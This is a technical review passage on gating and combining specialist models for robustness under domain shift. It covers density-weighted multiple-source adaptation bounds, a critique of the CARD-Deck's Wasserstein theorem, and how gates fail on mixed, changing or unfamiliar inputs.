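$$h_z(x)=\frac{\sum_k z_k D_k(x)\,h_k(x)}{\sum_j z_j D_j(x)},$$

where the fixed numbers $z_k$ are never negative and add up to one. If $z_k$ is domain $k$'s share of the test data, the weight on specialist $k$ is the probability that $x$ came from domain $k$. For example, suppose an input has density 0.03 in domain A and 0.01 in domain B. With equal shares, A's specialist gets 75% of the weight. If only a tenth of the test data come from A, it gets 25%.

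When an input is equally likely in every domain, the densities cancel and the rule becomes a static blend with weights $z_k$. It approaches hard selection only when the input clearly belongs to one domain. The CARD-Deck's gate, by contrast, always drops half the networks, even when the two groups are almost equally close.

The guarantee applies when the target is a mixture of the source domains, $D_\lambda=\sum_k\lambda_kD_k$. Let $L$ be the loss, $f(x)$ the correct output and $\epsilon$ the largest average loss that any specialist has on its own domain. If the shares are known, one can set $z=\lambda$, and then

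$$\sum_x D_\lambda(x)\,L(h_\lambda(x),f(x))\;\le\;\sum_x\sum_k\lambda_kD_k(x)\,L(h_k(x),f(x))\;\le\;\epsilon.$$

The first step holds for convex losses, because the loss of an average is then at most the average of the losses. The denominator of the rule then cancels with $D_\lambda(x)$, which leaves each specialist's loss on its own domain. A specialist can be very inaccurate elsewhere without doing much harm, because it gets little weight there.

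The shares are usually unknown. Setting all the $z_k$ equal guarantees only that the loss is at most $k\epsilon$ for $k$ domains. With two domains the loss can reach $2\epsilon-\epsilon^2$, which is 9.75% if $\epsilon$ is 5%. But Mansour and colleagues prove that, for any $\delta>0$, some single choice of $z$ keeps the loss below $\epsilon+\delta$ on every mixture.

The proof uses a $z$ for which the combined model has nearly the same loss, $\gamma$, on every source domain. A fixed-point theorem shows that such a $z$ exists, after a small adjustment to keep the rule continuous. The loss on any mixture is an average of the losses on its domains, so it is also about $\gamma$. For the mixture whose shares equal $z$, the earlier result limits the loss to about $\epsilon$, so $\gamma$ is at most about $\epsilon$.

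Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, also analyse hard selection of the specialist whose domain has the highest density at $x$. If each of $k$ specialists has a loss of at most $\epsilon$ on its own domain, hard selection has a loss of at most $k\epsilon$ on any mixture of those domains. Because hard selection doesn't average predictions, this bound doesn't require a convex loss and also applies to the ordinary error rate. Selecting between two specialists that each have 5% error on their own domain would therefore give at most 10% error on any mixture of the two domains.

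These guarantees only limit the worst case, so they don't imply that density weighting beats plain averaging on a particular problem. Averaging can do better than $\epsilon$ when the specialists' errors cancel.

### What the rule assumes

The proof requires the same input to have the same correct label in every domain. The best $z$ also depends on this shared labelling rule, and finding that $z$ takes some labelled data from each source domain. If one $z$ must work for every labelling rule consistent with the specialists' low losses on their own domains, Mansour and colleagues can guarantee only a loss of at most $3\epsilon+\delta$.

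The most demanding assumption is that the densities are known. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and estimating a density over so many dimensions takes a great deal of data. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2020), in *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, avoid the problem by training a classifier to tell which domain an input came from. If $Q(k\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to domain $k$, then by Bayes' rule

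$$D_k(x)=\frac{Q(k\mid x)\,D(x)}{Q(k)},$$

where $D(x)$ is the density of $x$ in the pooled data and $Q(k)$ is domain $k$'s share of them. $D(x)$ is the same for every domain and cancels from the rule. Given equal amounts of data from two domains, a classifier that gives them 75% and 25% has found that the input is three times as dense in one as in the other, without estimating either density.

Training the classifier requires only unlabelled data, but the data from all the domains must be pooled, whereas each domain's owner could estimate a density separately. In experiments by Cortes and colleagues, the classifier-based gate was more accurate than the density-based one on every task and needed fewer samples.

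Some distance-based gates are special cases of the density-weighted rule. For example, the text gate of Bertolissi and colleagues starts from the weights that the rule would give, with equal $z_k$, if every cluster's embeddings followed a bell curve with the same width in all directions and across all clusters. If the clusters have other shapes or sizes, the cluster with the nearest centre may not be the one with the highest density at the input.

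Most gates also compare only a summary of the input, such as its spectrum. The proof still works if the summary captures everything that makes an input more likely in one domain than in another; otherwise, the cancellation fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Finding the weights and testing the rule

The 2008 proof shows that a good $z$ exists but not how to find it. *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (2017) gave a practical method for squared loss and extended the theory to cases where the same input can have different labels with different probabilities. Hoffman and colleagues then covered cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Their algorithm searches for the $z$ that makes the losses on the source domains as equal as possible. It can stop at a local optimum, but this is easy to detect because the losses are almost equal at the global optimum.

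They tested the rule on three collections of digits: house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN) and two sets of handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS). They estimated the densities from a network's internal features and used 200 labelled images from each domain to find $z$. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Method | SVHN | MNIST | USPS | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The domain's own specialist | 92.3 | 99.2 | 96.6 | – |
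| Plain averaging | 75.7 | 91.3 | 92.2 | 80.7 |
| Density weighting | 91.4 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 93.6 |
| One network trained on all three | 90.9 | 99.1 | 96.0 | 93.3 |

Density weighting scores within one point of the right specialist on each domain and 13 points above plain averaging on the combined test set. This gain is far larger than any in the CARD-Deck because the specialists do poorly outside their own domains. The MNIST specialist gets only 15.7% of the house numbers right, so including it in an average lowers accuracy considerably.

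The gain over averaging was smaller on photographs of office objects. Density weighting raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.2% on pictures from Amazon's website. It raised accuracy by less than one point each on pictures from a webcam and a digital SLR camera, because the specialists for those two cameras do almost equally well on each other's images.

One network trained on all the data was about as accurate as the gate on the digits and one point worse, on average, on the office objects. Unlike that network, the gate can be used when the owners of the data can share their models but not the labelled data. All these test sets were single source domains or mixtures of them, which is the case the theorem covers.

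### Targets that are not mixtures of the sources

For any other target $P$, Mansour and colleagues bound the loss using the *Rényi divergence*, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Its exponential form, for a chosen number $\alpha>1$, is

$$d_\alpha(P\|Q)=\Big[\sum_x\frac{P(x)^\alpha}{Q(x)^{\alpha-1}}\Big]^{\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}.$$

This equals 1 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they separate. If $Q$ is the mixture of source domains closest to $P$ and no single loss exceeds $M$, a suitable density-weighted rule satisfies

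$$\text{loss on }P\;\le\;\big[d_\alpha(P\|Q)\,(\epsilon+\delta)\big]^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}M^{\frac1\alpha}.$$

The bound is easiest to interpret when $\alpha$ is infinite. Then $d_\infty$ is the largest ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$, and the loss is at most $d_\infty(\epsilon+\delta)$. In one experiment with artificial data, Mansour and colleagues used four clusters of points. One source contained clusters 1, 2 and 3, the other contained 1, 3 and 4, and the target contained all four in equal shares. No mixture of the sources matches this target. In an even mixture, clusters 2 and 4 each have a share of one sixth instead of one quarter, so the target is never more than 1.5 times as dense as the mixture. The loss is therefore at most about $1.5\epsilon$.

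If the target contains inputs that never occur in any source domain, the divergence is infinite and the bound is vacuous. Many corruptions come close to this. For example, a training set of clear photographs contains practically no heavily fogged ones, so the theorem gives no useful bound for them.

The bound also can't be made much tighter without more information. Suppose all the source domains are identical and so are all the specialists, so a gate has nothing to choose between. Mansour and colleagues construct a target with more of the inputs that the specialists get wrong. With $\epsilon=0.05$, $M=1$, $\alpha=2$ and a divergence $d_2$ of 4, the upper bound is about 0.45, and the loss on such a target reaches 0.39. Another target just as far from the training data could contain more of the easy inputs and have a lower loss than on the source domains, so distance doesn't distinguish between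 the two targets.

If each source's labelling rule differs from the target's by an average loss of at most $\tau$ on the target data, the bound gains a separate term, $k\tau$. In the earlier example of hospitals with different grading scales, this term would remain even if the gate computed every density exactly.

### The 2026 robust gate for language models

A language model assigns a probability to every text, so it can supply the density that the rule needs. In February 2026, Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, extended the theory to such models. Each of $p$ frozen experts $\hat\pi_k$ approximates the texts of one domain, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most $\epsilon_k$. The combined model is

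$$\pi_g(x)=\sum_k g(x,k)\,\hat\pi_k(x),$$

where $x$ is a whole text and the gate's weights $g(x,k)$ add up to one for each text. The combined probabilities must also add up to one over all texts, which restricts the gate further. Among the gates that satisfy this, Cortes and colleagues look for the one with the smallest divergence on the worst possible mixture of domains.

They first show a limit for static gates. If the domains have no texts in common, the worst-case divergence of any static gate is at least $\log\sum_k e^{\epsilon_k}$, which is $\epsilon+\log p$ when all the errors equal $\epsilon$. They then prove that there is a gate $g^*$ that satisfies, for every mixture $\lambda$,

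$$\mathrm{KL}[p_\lambda\|\pi_{g^*}]\;\le\;\log\sum_k e^{\epsilon_k}-H-J_\lambda.$$

$H$ measures how much the experts overlap. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $J_\lambda$ is the average divergence of each domain from the mixture, so it is large when the test data combine very different domains.

For an even mixture of $p$ separate domains, $J_\lambda=\log p$ and the bound falls to $\epsilon$. If all the test texts come from one of those domains, $J_\lambda$ is zero and the bound is $\epsilon+\log p$, no better than the limit for a static gate. No gate can avoid the extra $\log p$ for every domain, because separate domains share a total probability of one and at least one of them gets $1/p$ or less.

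A static blend of $p$ experts with equal weights gives every text at least $1/p$ of the probability that the best expert gives it. Its log-probability for the whole text is therefore at most $\log p$ below the best expert's. With three experts and texts of 128 tokens, the loss is at most about 0.009 nats per token.

A static blend of whole-text probabilities also adapts to the preceding text. After a passage $h$, its next-token prediction weights expert $k$ in proportion to $w_k\hat\pi_k(h)$, where $w_k$ is the expert's fixed weight and $\hat\pi_k(h)$ is the probability it assigns to $h$. This is the density-weighted rule, with the experts' own probabilities as the densities.

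#### Results on text and code

Cortes and colleagues trained three small experts on Wikipedia, computer code and educational web pages, with 80,000 sequences of 128 tokens for each. A gate with about 290,000 parameters combined them. They compared it with single networks of about the same total size, and repeated the main comparison with three experts of 1.6 billion parameters each. The figures are the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better:

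| Model | About 20 million parameters | About 4.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One network trained on all the data | 5.133 | 4.829 |
| Mixture of experts trained jointly | 5.080 | – |
| Frozen experts with the robust gate | 4.994 | 4.734 |

Cortes and colleagues found that the small gated model was better than the single network by 0.10 to 0.18 on all seven test mixtures. The mixtures contained the same three domains in different proportions, so the result is evidence of robustness to changed proportions but not to a new domain.

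The results don't show that the gate causes the gain, because there was no comparison with a static blend of the same experts. A gate that blends whole-text probabilities cannot beat the best expert for a text, and an equal blend is at most 0.009 per token behind that expert. If the tests scored whole sequences this way, as the theory does, an equal blend would have reached about 5.003 or better. In that case, nearly all of the lead over the single network must come from training separate experts.

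In an artificial test, one domain contained sequences that count up and the other contained sequences that count down. At every test proportion, the gated model beat a single network trained on an even mixture of the two. When each domain made up 30% to 70% of the data, it also beat single networks retrained on the exact test proportions. Cortes and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the two rules. But the direction of counting is clear from any two consecutive numbers, so a single network could in principle learn both rules. The networks had only one layer, and their small size may partly explain the result.

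The gate also needs the complete text to set the weights, so it is impractical for generating text one token at a time. Cortes and colleagues therefore trained a second router to imitate the gate using only the preceding tokens, and this router did almost as well in the artificial test.

### The CARD-Deck's theorem

Diffenderfer and colleagues support their gate with a different theorem, about distances between images instead of densities. They define a classifier's robustness on a set of images as the average distance from each image to the nearest altered version that the classifier misclassifies. An image that it already misclassifies has distance zero.

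Let $R_a$ be the robustness of specialist $a$ on data with its own augmentation, $\mathcal D_a$, and let $R_{a,c}$ be its robustness on data with corruption $c$, $\mathcal D_c$. If the gate picks specialist $a$ for corruption $c$ with probability $w_c^a$, the theorem states that

$$\sum_{a,c}w_c^a\,\lvert R_{a,c}-R_a\rvert\;\le\;\sum_{a,c}w_c^a\,W(\mathcal D_c,\mathcal D_a).$$

$W$ is a *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that the images of one set must move to turn it into the other. Here images are matched only within their class, so a frog image is matched only with another frog image. The theorem holds because moving an image by one unit can change its distance to the nearest error by at most one unit.

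The theorem doesn't support Diffenderfer and colleagues' conclusion that a deck with a suitable gate is "provably better than using a single classifier". They draw this conclusion because the gate can select the specialist with the smallest Wasserstein distance.

#### A smaller bound can go with a larger error

Suppose specialists A and B both have a robustness of 3 on their own data, and the corrupted images are at distance 1 from A's data and 2 from B's. On the corrupted images, A's robustness must be between 2 and 4 and B's between 1 and 5. A gate that minimises distance picks A, but B may be the more robust of the two. To prove that A is better, one would need

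$$R_A-W_A>R_B+W_B,$$

where $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the two distances. This can never hold when the specialists are equally robust at home.

Greater robustness in this sense doesn't guarantee higher accuracy either. If a classifier gets half the images wrong and the rest are at distance 4 from an error, its robustness is 2 and its accuracy is 50%. If another classifier gets every image right and each is at distance 1 from an error, its robustness is only 1 but its accuracy is 100%.

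#### The specialists are not equally robust

The theorem limits only the change in robustness, so each specialist's starting robustness also matters. If A has a robustness of 2 on its own domain and is at distance 1 from the corrupted images, its robustness on those images is at least 1. If B has a robustness of 5 on its own domain and is at distance 3, its robustness on them is at least 2, so B has the better guarantee even though it is more distant.

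The better model can also change while the distances stay the same. This happened in the CARD-Deck on impulse noise, where heavier pruning made the AugMix network outperform the Gaussian one.

#### The gate doesn't measure the distance in the theorem

The CARD-Deck's gate compares scaled frequency spectra, and two sets of images can have identical spectra and still be far apart in Wasserstein distance. For example, turning every photograph upside down leaves its radially averaged spectrum unchanged but moves most of its pixels. The theorem's distance also depends on the class of each test image, which isn't available to the gate. Diffenderfer and colleagues give no result that links the two distances.

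#### What the theorem does support

If the corrupted data are very close to a specialist's training data in Wasserstein distance, that specialist keeps nearly all of its robustness. Among specialists that are equally robust on their own training data, the nearest one has the highest guaranteed minimum robustness, so choosing it is reasonable when nothing else is known.

The theorem also gives a reason to train with several kinds of augmentation. A different kind may be closer to a new corruption, whereas adding more images with the same kind doesn't reduce the distance. But the theorem doesn't settle whether to choose among the resulting networks or average them, because it bounds the robustness of individual specialists, and their average is a different classifier that may be more robust than any of them.

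## What gates do with inputs they were not built for

A similarity gate relies on the assumptions that the inputs it scores together come from one domain and that this domain resembles one of its reference sets. A benchmark that presents one corruption at a time ensures that the first assumption holds. In practice, either assumption can fail, and the gate will still select a specialist.

### Mixed batches

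The CARD-Deck's gate makes one choice for every 100 images. If the batch contains both noisy and foggy images, some of them go to the wrong specialist. The unpruned ResNet-18 networks of Diffenderfer and colleagues show how much this can cost. The AugMix network is about ten points better on fog, and the Gaussian network is about ten points better on Gaussian noise. Accuracy on a mixed batch follows from their scores on each corruption alone, which are in the first and last rows:

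| Noisy share of the batch | AugMix network for all (%) | Gaussian network for all (%) | Better network for each image type (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2 | 81.9 | 92.2 |
| 10% | 91.2 | 82.8 | 92.1 |
| 25% | 89.6 | 84.3 | 92.0 |
| 50% | 87.0 | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| 100% | 81.7 | 91.3 | 91.3 |

If a batch is half noisy and half foggy images, using either network for the whole batch gives about 87% accuracy, almost five points less than choosing a network separately for each type. If a batch is mostly one type, a few images of the other do little harm, because each one sent to the wrong network loses only about ten points of expected accuracy.

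The gate averages the scaled spectra of all the images in a batch, so its choice tends to follow the majority. If half the images matched one reference exactly and half matched the other, the average would lie midway between the two references, and small incidental differences would decide between them. If a stream shuffles all 15 corruptions together, nearly every batch has the same average spectrum, so the gate makes the same choice almost every time and half the specialised models go unused.

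Plain averaging doesn't have this problem, because it weights all the networks equally, whatever the batch. Among the ResNet-18 networks with about 80% of their weights removed, a single AugMix network has a mean accuracy of 85.9% over Gaussian noise and fog, and a single Gaussian network has 85.8%. Averaging the predictions of three of each gives 90.6%. A gated deck of six would use only the three networks of one kind. Those three should do better than a single network, but probably not by enough to close this gap. The gate's advantage of 0.1 or 0.2 points on the benchmark could become a clear disadvantage on mixed data.

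#### Soft weights for each batch

Soft weights limit the damage. When a batch is evenly mixed, they can approach equal weights, which amounts to plain averaging.

In *The Mean is the Mirage*, Ambekar, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2026) use soft weights to combine models that different hospitals trained on their own data. They argue that selecting one model per batch is "prone to failure" when the data are unknown, changing or mixed, but their results don't include this method as a baseline.

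Their method runs every model on a batch of 32 images and computes the average entropy $E_k$ of model $k$'s predictions. Entropy is low when a model puts most of its probability on one class. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the weights are

$$w_k=\frac{1/E_k}{\sum_j 1/E_j}.$$

Two models with entropies of 0.2 and 0.6 get weights of 75% and 25%. The method then averages the models' parameters with these weights and runs the merged network. The final layer, where the models differ most, gets separate weights that favour models whose entropy is close to that of the most reliable one. A model is rated more reliable if its entropy is lower and its predictions change less when the images are altered slightly.

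Ambekar and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets, using two vision transformers of the same size but with different patch sizes. They left out one domain at a time and used it as the target. The method beat plain averaging of the models' predictions in all 18 comparisons, by two points on average. The gain ranged from 0.2 points on skin images to 5.7 on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The method also beat merging the parameters with equal weights in every comparison. Because each target was a single domain, these results are better evidence about unfamiliar domains than about batches that mix domains.

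The method loses the gate's saving in computation because every model must run before the merged one does. All images in a batch still share one set of weights. Ambekar and colleagues acknowledge that entropy can be misleading when the shift is severe, because a model may be confident and wrong.

#### Selecting similar data for each image

Bao, Zhao and colleagues, in *Ramen*, make a separate adjustment for each image. They adapt a single network, CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. For each test image, the method works as follows:

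1. Compute the image's features, its predicted class and the gradient that would make the prediction more confident, and store all three.
2. Find the most similar stored images, taking the same number from each predicted class.
3. Combine their stored gradients and use the result to adjust the network's normalisation layers.
4. Classify the image, then restore the original network.

Bao and colleagues tested this on streams that shuffled all the domains together. The streams in the first three rows below each mix 15 corruptions, and the DomainNet stream mixes six picture styles, such as photographs and sketches.

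| Test set | No adaptation (%) | Best other method (%) | Ramen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 61.3 | 71.4 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 37.1 | 42.7 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-C | 41.6 | 46.7 | 49.2 |
| DomainNet | 55.6 | 56.5 | 57.1 |

They also measured how well similarity identifies a domain. Among the most similar 10% of image pairs from CIFAR-100-C, only 40.1% had the same corruption, compared with 6.7% expected by chance. A gate that identified each image's corruption from its closest match in these features would therefore often be wrong. Many of the mistakes would be harmless, because images from the wrong domain often had a related corruption, such as shot noise instead of Gaussian noise, and the same specialist may suit both.

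A gate for fixed specialists could use the same idea by sorting a queue of images into similar groups and choosing once for each group. However, storing past data takes memory. On CIFAR-100-C, Ramen used about twice as much graphics memory as ordinary adaptation, and its store could hold 75,000 images, half of the test stream. Bao and colleagues found that reducing the store to 30,000 images lowered accuracy only slightly.

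### Single images and small batches

Choosing separately for each image avoids mixing domains but makes the input statistic noisier. Suppose the average value of a statistic differs by $\Delta$ between two domains, and individual images vary around each average in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a gate averages the statistic over $M$ independent images and picks the nearer domain, its error rate is

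$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{M}}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. When $\Delta=\sigma$, the gate is wrong 31% of the time with one image, 6% with ten and less than once in a million times with 100.

With the noise and fog figures above, a gate error rate of 31% would lower accuracy by about three points, assuming that the gate's mistakes are unrelated to how hard each image is to classify. On batches from a single domain, a gate that chose a model for each image would therefore do about three points worse than one that chose a single model for the whole batch. On an evenly mixed batch, choosing for each image would reach 88.7%, compared with 87% for a single choice. The best batch size depends on how thoroughly the domains are mixed.

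The formula also assumes that the images are independent. Consecutive video frames show much the same scene, so each adds less information. If the statistic has a correlation of $\rho$ between any two images, then $M$ images are worth only

$$\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, a batch of 100 is worth about nine independent images, and the error rate in the example rises from almost zero to 6.5%.

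Stored data can make up for a small batch. Ramen's accuracy hardly changed between batches of one and batches of 100, because most of the images it used for each adjustment came from its store. The store helps less at the start of a stream, when it is nearly empty.

### Combined and changing corruptions

A photograph can be both blurred by a moving camera and noisy from poor light. CIFAR-10-C applies one corruption at a time, so its scores don't show how a gate handles such combinations.

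CARD-Deck's statistic depends mostly on high frequencies, so the order in which corruptions are applied matters. In the earlier three-band example, an ordinary photograph had power (100, 10, 1) in its low, middle and high bands. Suppose blur keeps 90%, 30% and 5% of the power in these bands, and noise adds three units to each.

| Order | Resulting power | Distance to AugMix reference | Distance to Gaussian reference |
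|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, then noise | 93, 6, 3.05 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Noise, then blur | 92.7, 3.9, 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The gate picks the Gaussian group for the first image and the AugMix group for the second, although both images have the same two corruptions. Noise hides the high-frequency evidence of blur in the first image, while blur removes most of the evidence of noise in the second. Neither choice is necessarily wrong, but each depends on only one of the corruptions. Averaging the two groups might be safer, since both have trained on relevant data.

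Corruptions that change over time cause less trouble if the changes are rare. If a stream switches between noise and fog every 1,000 images and is processed in batches of 100, about one batch in ten contains a switch. On average, a quarter of that batch goes to the wrong specialist. The loss is about 2.5 points on the affected batch but only 0.25 points over the whole stream.

A gate can react faster if it gives recent inputs more weight. Wong (2026), in *Affinity Is Not Enough*, replaces the current input $x_t$ with a running total,

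$$h_t=\beta h_{t-1}+x_t,$$

where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1 and the gate's memory lasts roughly $1/(1-\beta)$ steps. In an artificial task, the domain changed halfway through each sequence of eight inputs. A gate that weighted all eight equally did no better than chance, with 50% accuracy, while one with $\beta=0.75$ reached 99.4%. When Wong let training set $\beta$, it settled between 0.67 and 0.83 on this task, a memory of three to six steps. In a task where the domain never changed, it settled between 0.95 and 0.97, or 20 to 33 steps. No single memory length suits both.

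Wong also tested whether a gate could switch experts one step before a change became visible. An ordinary gate gave the correct expert a probability of 0.6%. Adding memory raised this to 30%. Adding a predictor of the next input gave no improvement by itself, but adding it together with memory raised the probability to 75%. The combination worked by detecting when the running total had reached the level that usually preceded a switch, so it would presumably fail if domains lasted for unpredictable lengths of time.

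### Unfamiliar domains

The CARD-Deck's gate has no option to reject every reference set, so it picks the nearest one even when all of them are far away. This sometimes leads to bad choices even on the benchmark. The gate sent every JPEG-compressed image to the AugMix networks and 61% of the frosted images to the Gaussian ones. Among the unpruned ResNet-18 networks, however, the Gaussian ones were 2.2 points better on JPEG compression, and the AugMix ones were 1.4 points better on frost.

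Soft weights don't necessarily help, because they usually depend on the difference between distances, not their size. Suppose two specialists have references at 0 and 2 on a line, and the gate weights each in proportion to $\exp(-d^2/2)$, where $d$ is its distance from the input. For an input at 0.5, the nearer specialist gets 73% of the weight. For an input at −10, it gets practically 100%, even though that input is far from both references, where they are least informative about which specialist to use.

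#### A distance threshold

A simple remedy is to use the gate only when the nearest reference is close enough. If $g_k(x)$ is the gate's usual weight for specialist $k$, out of $K$ specialists, the rule becomes

$$w_k(x)=\begin{cases}g_k(x) & \text{if } d_{\min}(x)\le t,\\ 1/K & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Setting the threshold $t$ requires no labels. One can set aside some of each specialist's training images, measure their distances to the nearest reference and choose a $t$ that 99% of them fall below. About 1% of familiar inputs will then trigger plain averaging unnecessarily. If the gate works on batches, the set-aside images must be in batches of the same size, because batch averages vary less than single images.

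The threshold measures how unusual the data are, not which specialist does best on them. Fog may be far from both of the CARD-Deck's reference sets, yet the AugMix networks handle it well. With the pruned ResNet-18 networks, falling back to the average of six would give 92.3% on fog, slightly below the 93.2% of one AugMix network. On JPEG compression, it would give 92.1% instead of 88.7%, partly because averaging six networks is more accurate than using one. In this deck, falling back unnecessarily loses little accuracy but doubles the number of networks to run. It would lose more accuracy with specialists that do very badly outside their own domains, such as the earlier digit classifiers.

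#### A gradual fallback

A threshold makes the system's behaviour change abruptly at one distance. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Memory*, use a gradual alternative to forecast quantities such as road traffic and energy use. Their system, REMIND, searches past records for situations like the current one and scores each match as

$$s=\exp(-d/\tau),$$

where $d$ is the distance and $\tau$ a fixed scale. Unlike weights that must add up to one, these scores can all be close to zero. A match at distance $\tau$ scores 0.37, and one at $5\tau$ scores 0.007.

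REMIND combines two forecasts, one based on what happened after similar past situations and the other mainly on current observations. A gate gives more weight to the second forecast when the matches are poor or when similar situations had very different outcomes. In a set of image specialists, plain averaging could replace the second forecast. However, the gate needs training, and it may not learn when to fall back if its training data contain no large shifts.

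### More specialists when the gate is unsure

Another option is to vary the number of specialists. Saliencro, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure*, do this in a language model with 16 small adapters as its experts. Their method, CARE, sorts the experts by the gate's weights, $p_{(1)}\ge p_{(2)}\ge\dots$, and uses the smallest number $k$ for which

$$p_{(1)}+\dots+p_{(k)}\ge\tau.$$

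With $\tau=0.85$ and four experts, weights of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 select only the first. Weights of 0.30, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.20 select all four, which is close to plain averaging. If the selected experts disagree strongly, CARE adds at most two more. Saliencro and colleagues set $\tau$ on a small unlabelled sample so that the model uses a chosen number of experts on average.

CARE used an average of four experts per token and reached 86.5% accuracy on eight tests of commonsense reasoning, compared with 86.0% for the best method that always used four. In a comparison over a range of budgets, it matched the accuracy of always using four experts with an average of only 3.5. The spread of the gate's weights and the disagreement between experts also helped to detect inputs unlike the training data.

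CARE depends on the gate being uncertain when it should be. In the example with references at 0 and 2, the distant input at −10 gives one specialist nearly all the weight, so CARE would select only that one. The disagreement check wouldn't help, because it needs at least two specialists to compare. A distance threshold would catch this case, so the two rules complement each other. In a deck like the CARD-Deck, using both groups whenever the gate is uncertain would also reduce the saving in computation.

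### Shifts that the input statistic misses

All these fallbacks fail when inputs from the new domain have ordinary values of the statistic the gate uses. This can happen when hospitals grade the same scan differently, or when a photograph shows an object in an unusual position but has much the same frequency spectrum as a typical one. RoHL's specialists brought only a small gain on such photographs, and the spectrum would give a gate little basis for choosing between the specialists. The distance to the nearest reference would also be normal, so a distance threshold would not trigger a fallback.

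A change in class proportions can change which specialist is more accurate. Suppose specialist A classifies 95% of animals and 80% of vehicles correctly, while specialist B classifies 85% of animals and 92% of vehicles correctly. If 80% of the images show animals and the rest show vehicles, A is 92% accurate and B is 86% accurate. If only 20% show animals, A is 83% accurate and B is 91% accurate. A gate that measures only noise or blur would choose the same specialist in both cases.

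The opposite problem arises when the statistic changes but the domain does not. A sharp photograph of gravel has a lot of fine detail, and a gate that uses high frequencies as a sign of noise may send it to the noise specialist. Averaging over a batch cancels such differences only if the subjects vary, so a camera that records only gravel will produce the same misleading statistic in every batch.

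Ramen partly addresses this by taking equal numbers of similar images from each predicted class, so that one common class doesn't dominate. This relies on reasonably accurate predictions. Ambekar and colleagues tested their entropy weights on PACS with batches in which up to 29 of the 32 images belonged to one class. Accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 86.2% in the standard test, so the skewed batches did no apparent harm. This may be because the weights come from the models' confidence rather than a direct comparison of images.

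Class proportions can also distort comparisons between mixed and separate domains. Bao and colleagues found that two adaptation methods did better on DomainNet with the domains mixed than with the domains separate. They attribute this to differences in class proportions between the domains, which mixing evens out.

### Specialists that become unreliable

A specialist can get worse while its inputs look the same, for example if it keeps adapting and collapses, or if a faulty component corrupts its output. Wong tested this with four experts of differing reliability, swapping the noise levels of a reliable expert and an unreliable one at step 500.

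One gate used only the input. The other also tracked each expert's recent errors. If expert $i$ has a mean squared error of $e_i[t]$ at step $t$, its running error is

$$v_i[t]=\alpha v_i[t-1]+(1-\alpha)e_i[t],$$

and the gate multiplies the expert's score by approximately $1/v_i[t]$ before computing the weights. These were the final losses, where lower is better:

| Gate | Reliability stays the same | Two experts swap |
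|---|---|---|
| Input only | 0.0815 | 0.1544 |
| Input and recent errors | 0.0734 | 0.0733 |

The gate that used only the input never recovered from the swap, while the other gate detected it within 20 steps and adjusted fully within 100. Its speed depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.95$, errors from before the swap still carry 36% of the weight in the running error after 20 steps, but less than 1% after 100. With $\alpha=0.70$, the gate adjusts in about 20 steps, but its estimates are noisier.

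Tracking errors requires the correct answers. A forecasting system gets them when the predicted time arrives, but an image classifier usually gets them only if someone labels some of its inputs. Without labels, the gate must rely on indirect signs, such as a model that starts assigning nearly everything to one class.

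## Test corruptions that resemble the gate's reference data

CIFAR-10-C resembles the data used to build the CARD-Deck. Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's 15 corruptions. Half the deck's networks were trained on Gaussian noise, and one of the gate's two reference sets consists of images with Gaussian noise added. A gate can do well on such a test even if similarity is a poor basis for choosing networks when corruptions resemble neither reference set.

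### Resemblance between training images and test corruptions

The problem also affects single networks. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one simple kind of augmentation, and tested them on motion blur, which none had trained on. Those trained with geometric changes, such as shifting the image, did much better than an ordinary network, while those trained with colour changes did no better. The training procedure, borrowed from AugMix, overlays several altered copies of an image, and overlaid copies that are slightly shifted look like a blur. A network can therefore train on images that resemble a test corruption even when that corruption is excluded from training.

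To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues described each alteration $t$ by how it changes a network's features on average:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the output of the last hidden layer of an ordinarily trained network, and the average runs over 100 images. The *minimal sample distance* between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is

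$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\rVert,$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ contains 100,000 random alterations drawn from the scheme, and the second term averages 100 random versions of the corruption.

The minimal sample distance depends only on the alteration closest to the corruption. Suppose the features are single numbers, the corruption is at 0, and a scheme produces alterations at 1 a tenth of the time and at 10 otherwise. The minimal sample distance is 1, although the scheme's average is 9.1 away. Mintun and colleagues justify using the closest alteration with an experiment in which the training images had either impulse noise or motion blur. The network's error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. A network can apparently learn to handle a corruption from a small share of similar examples.

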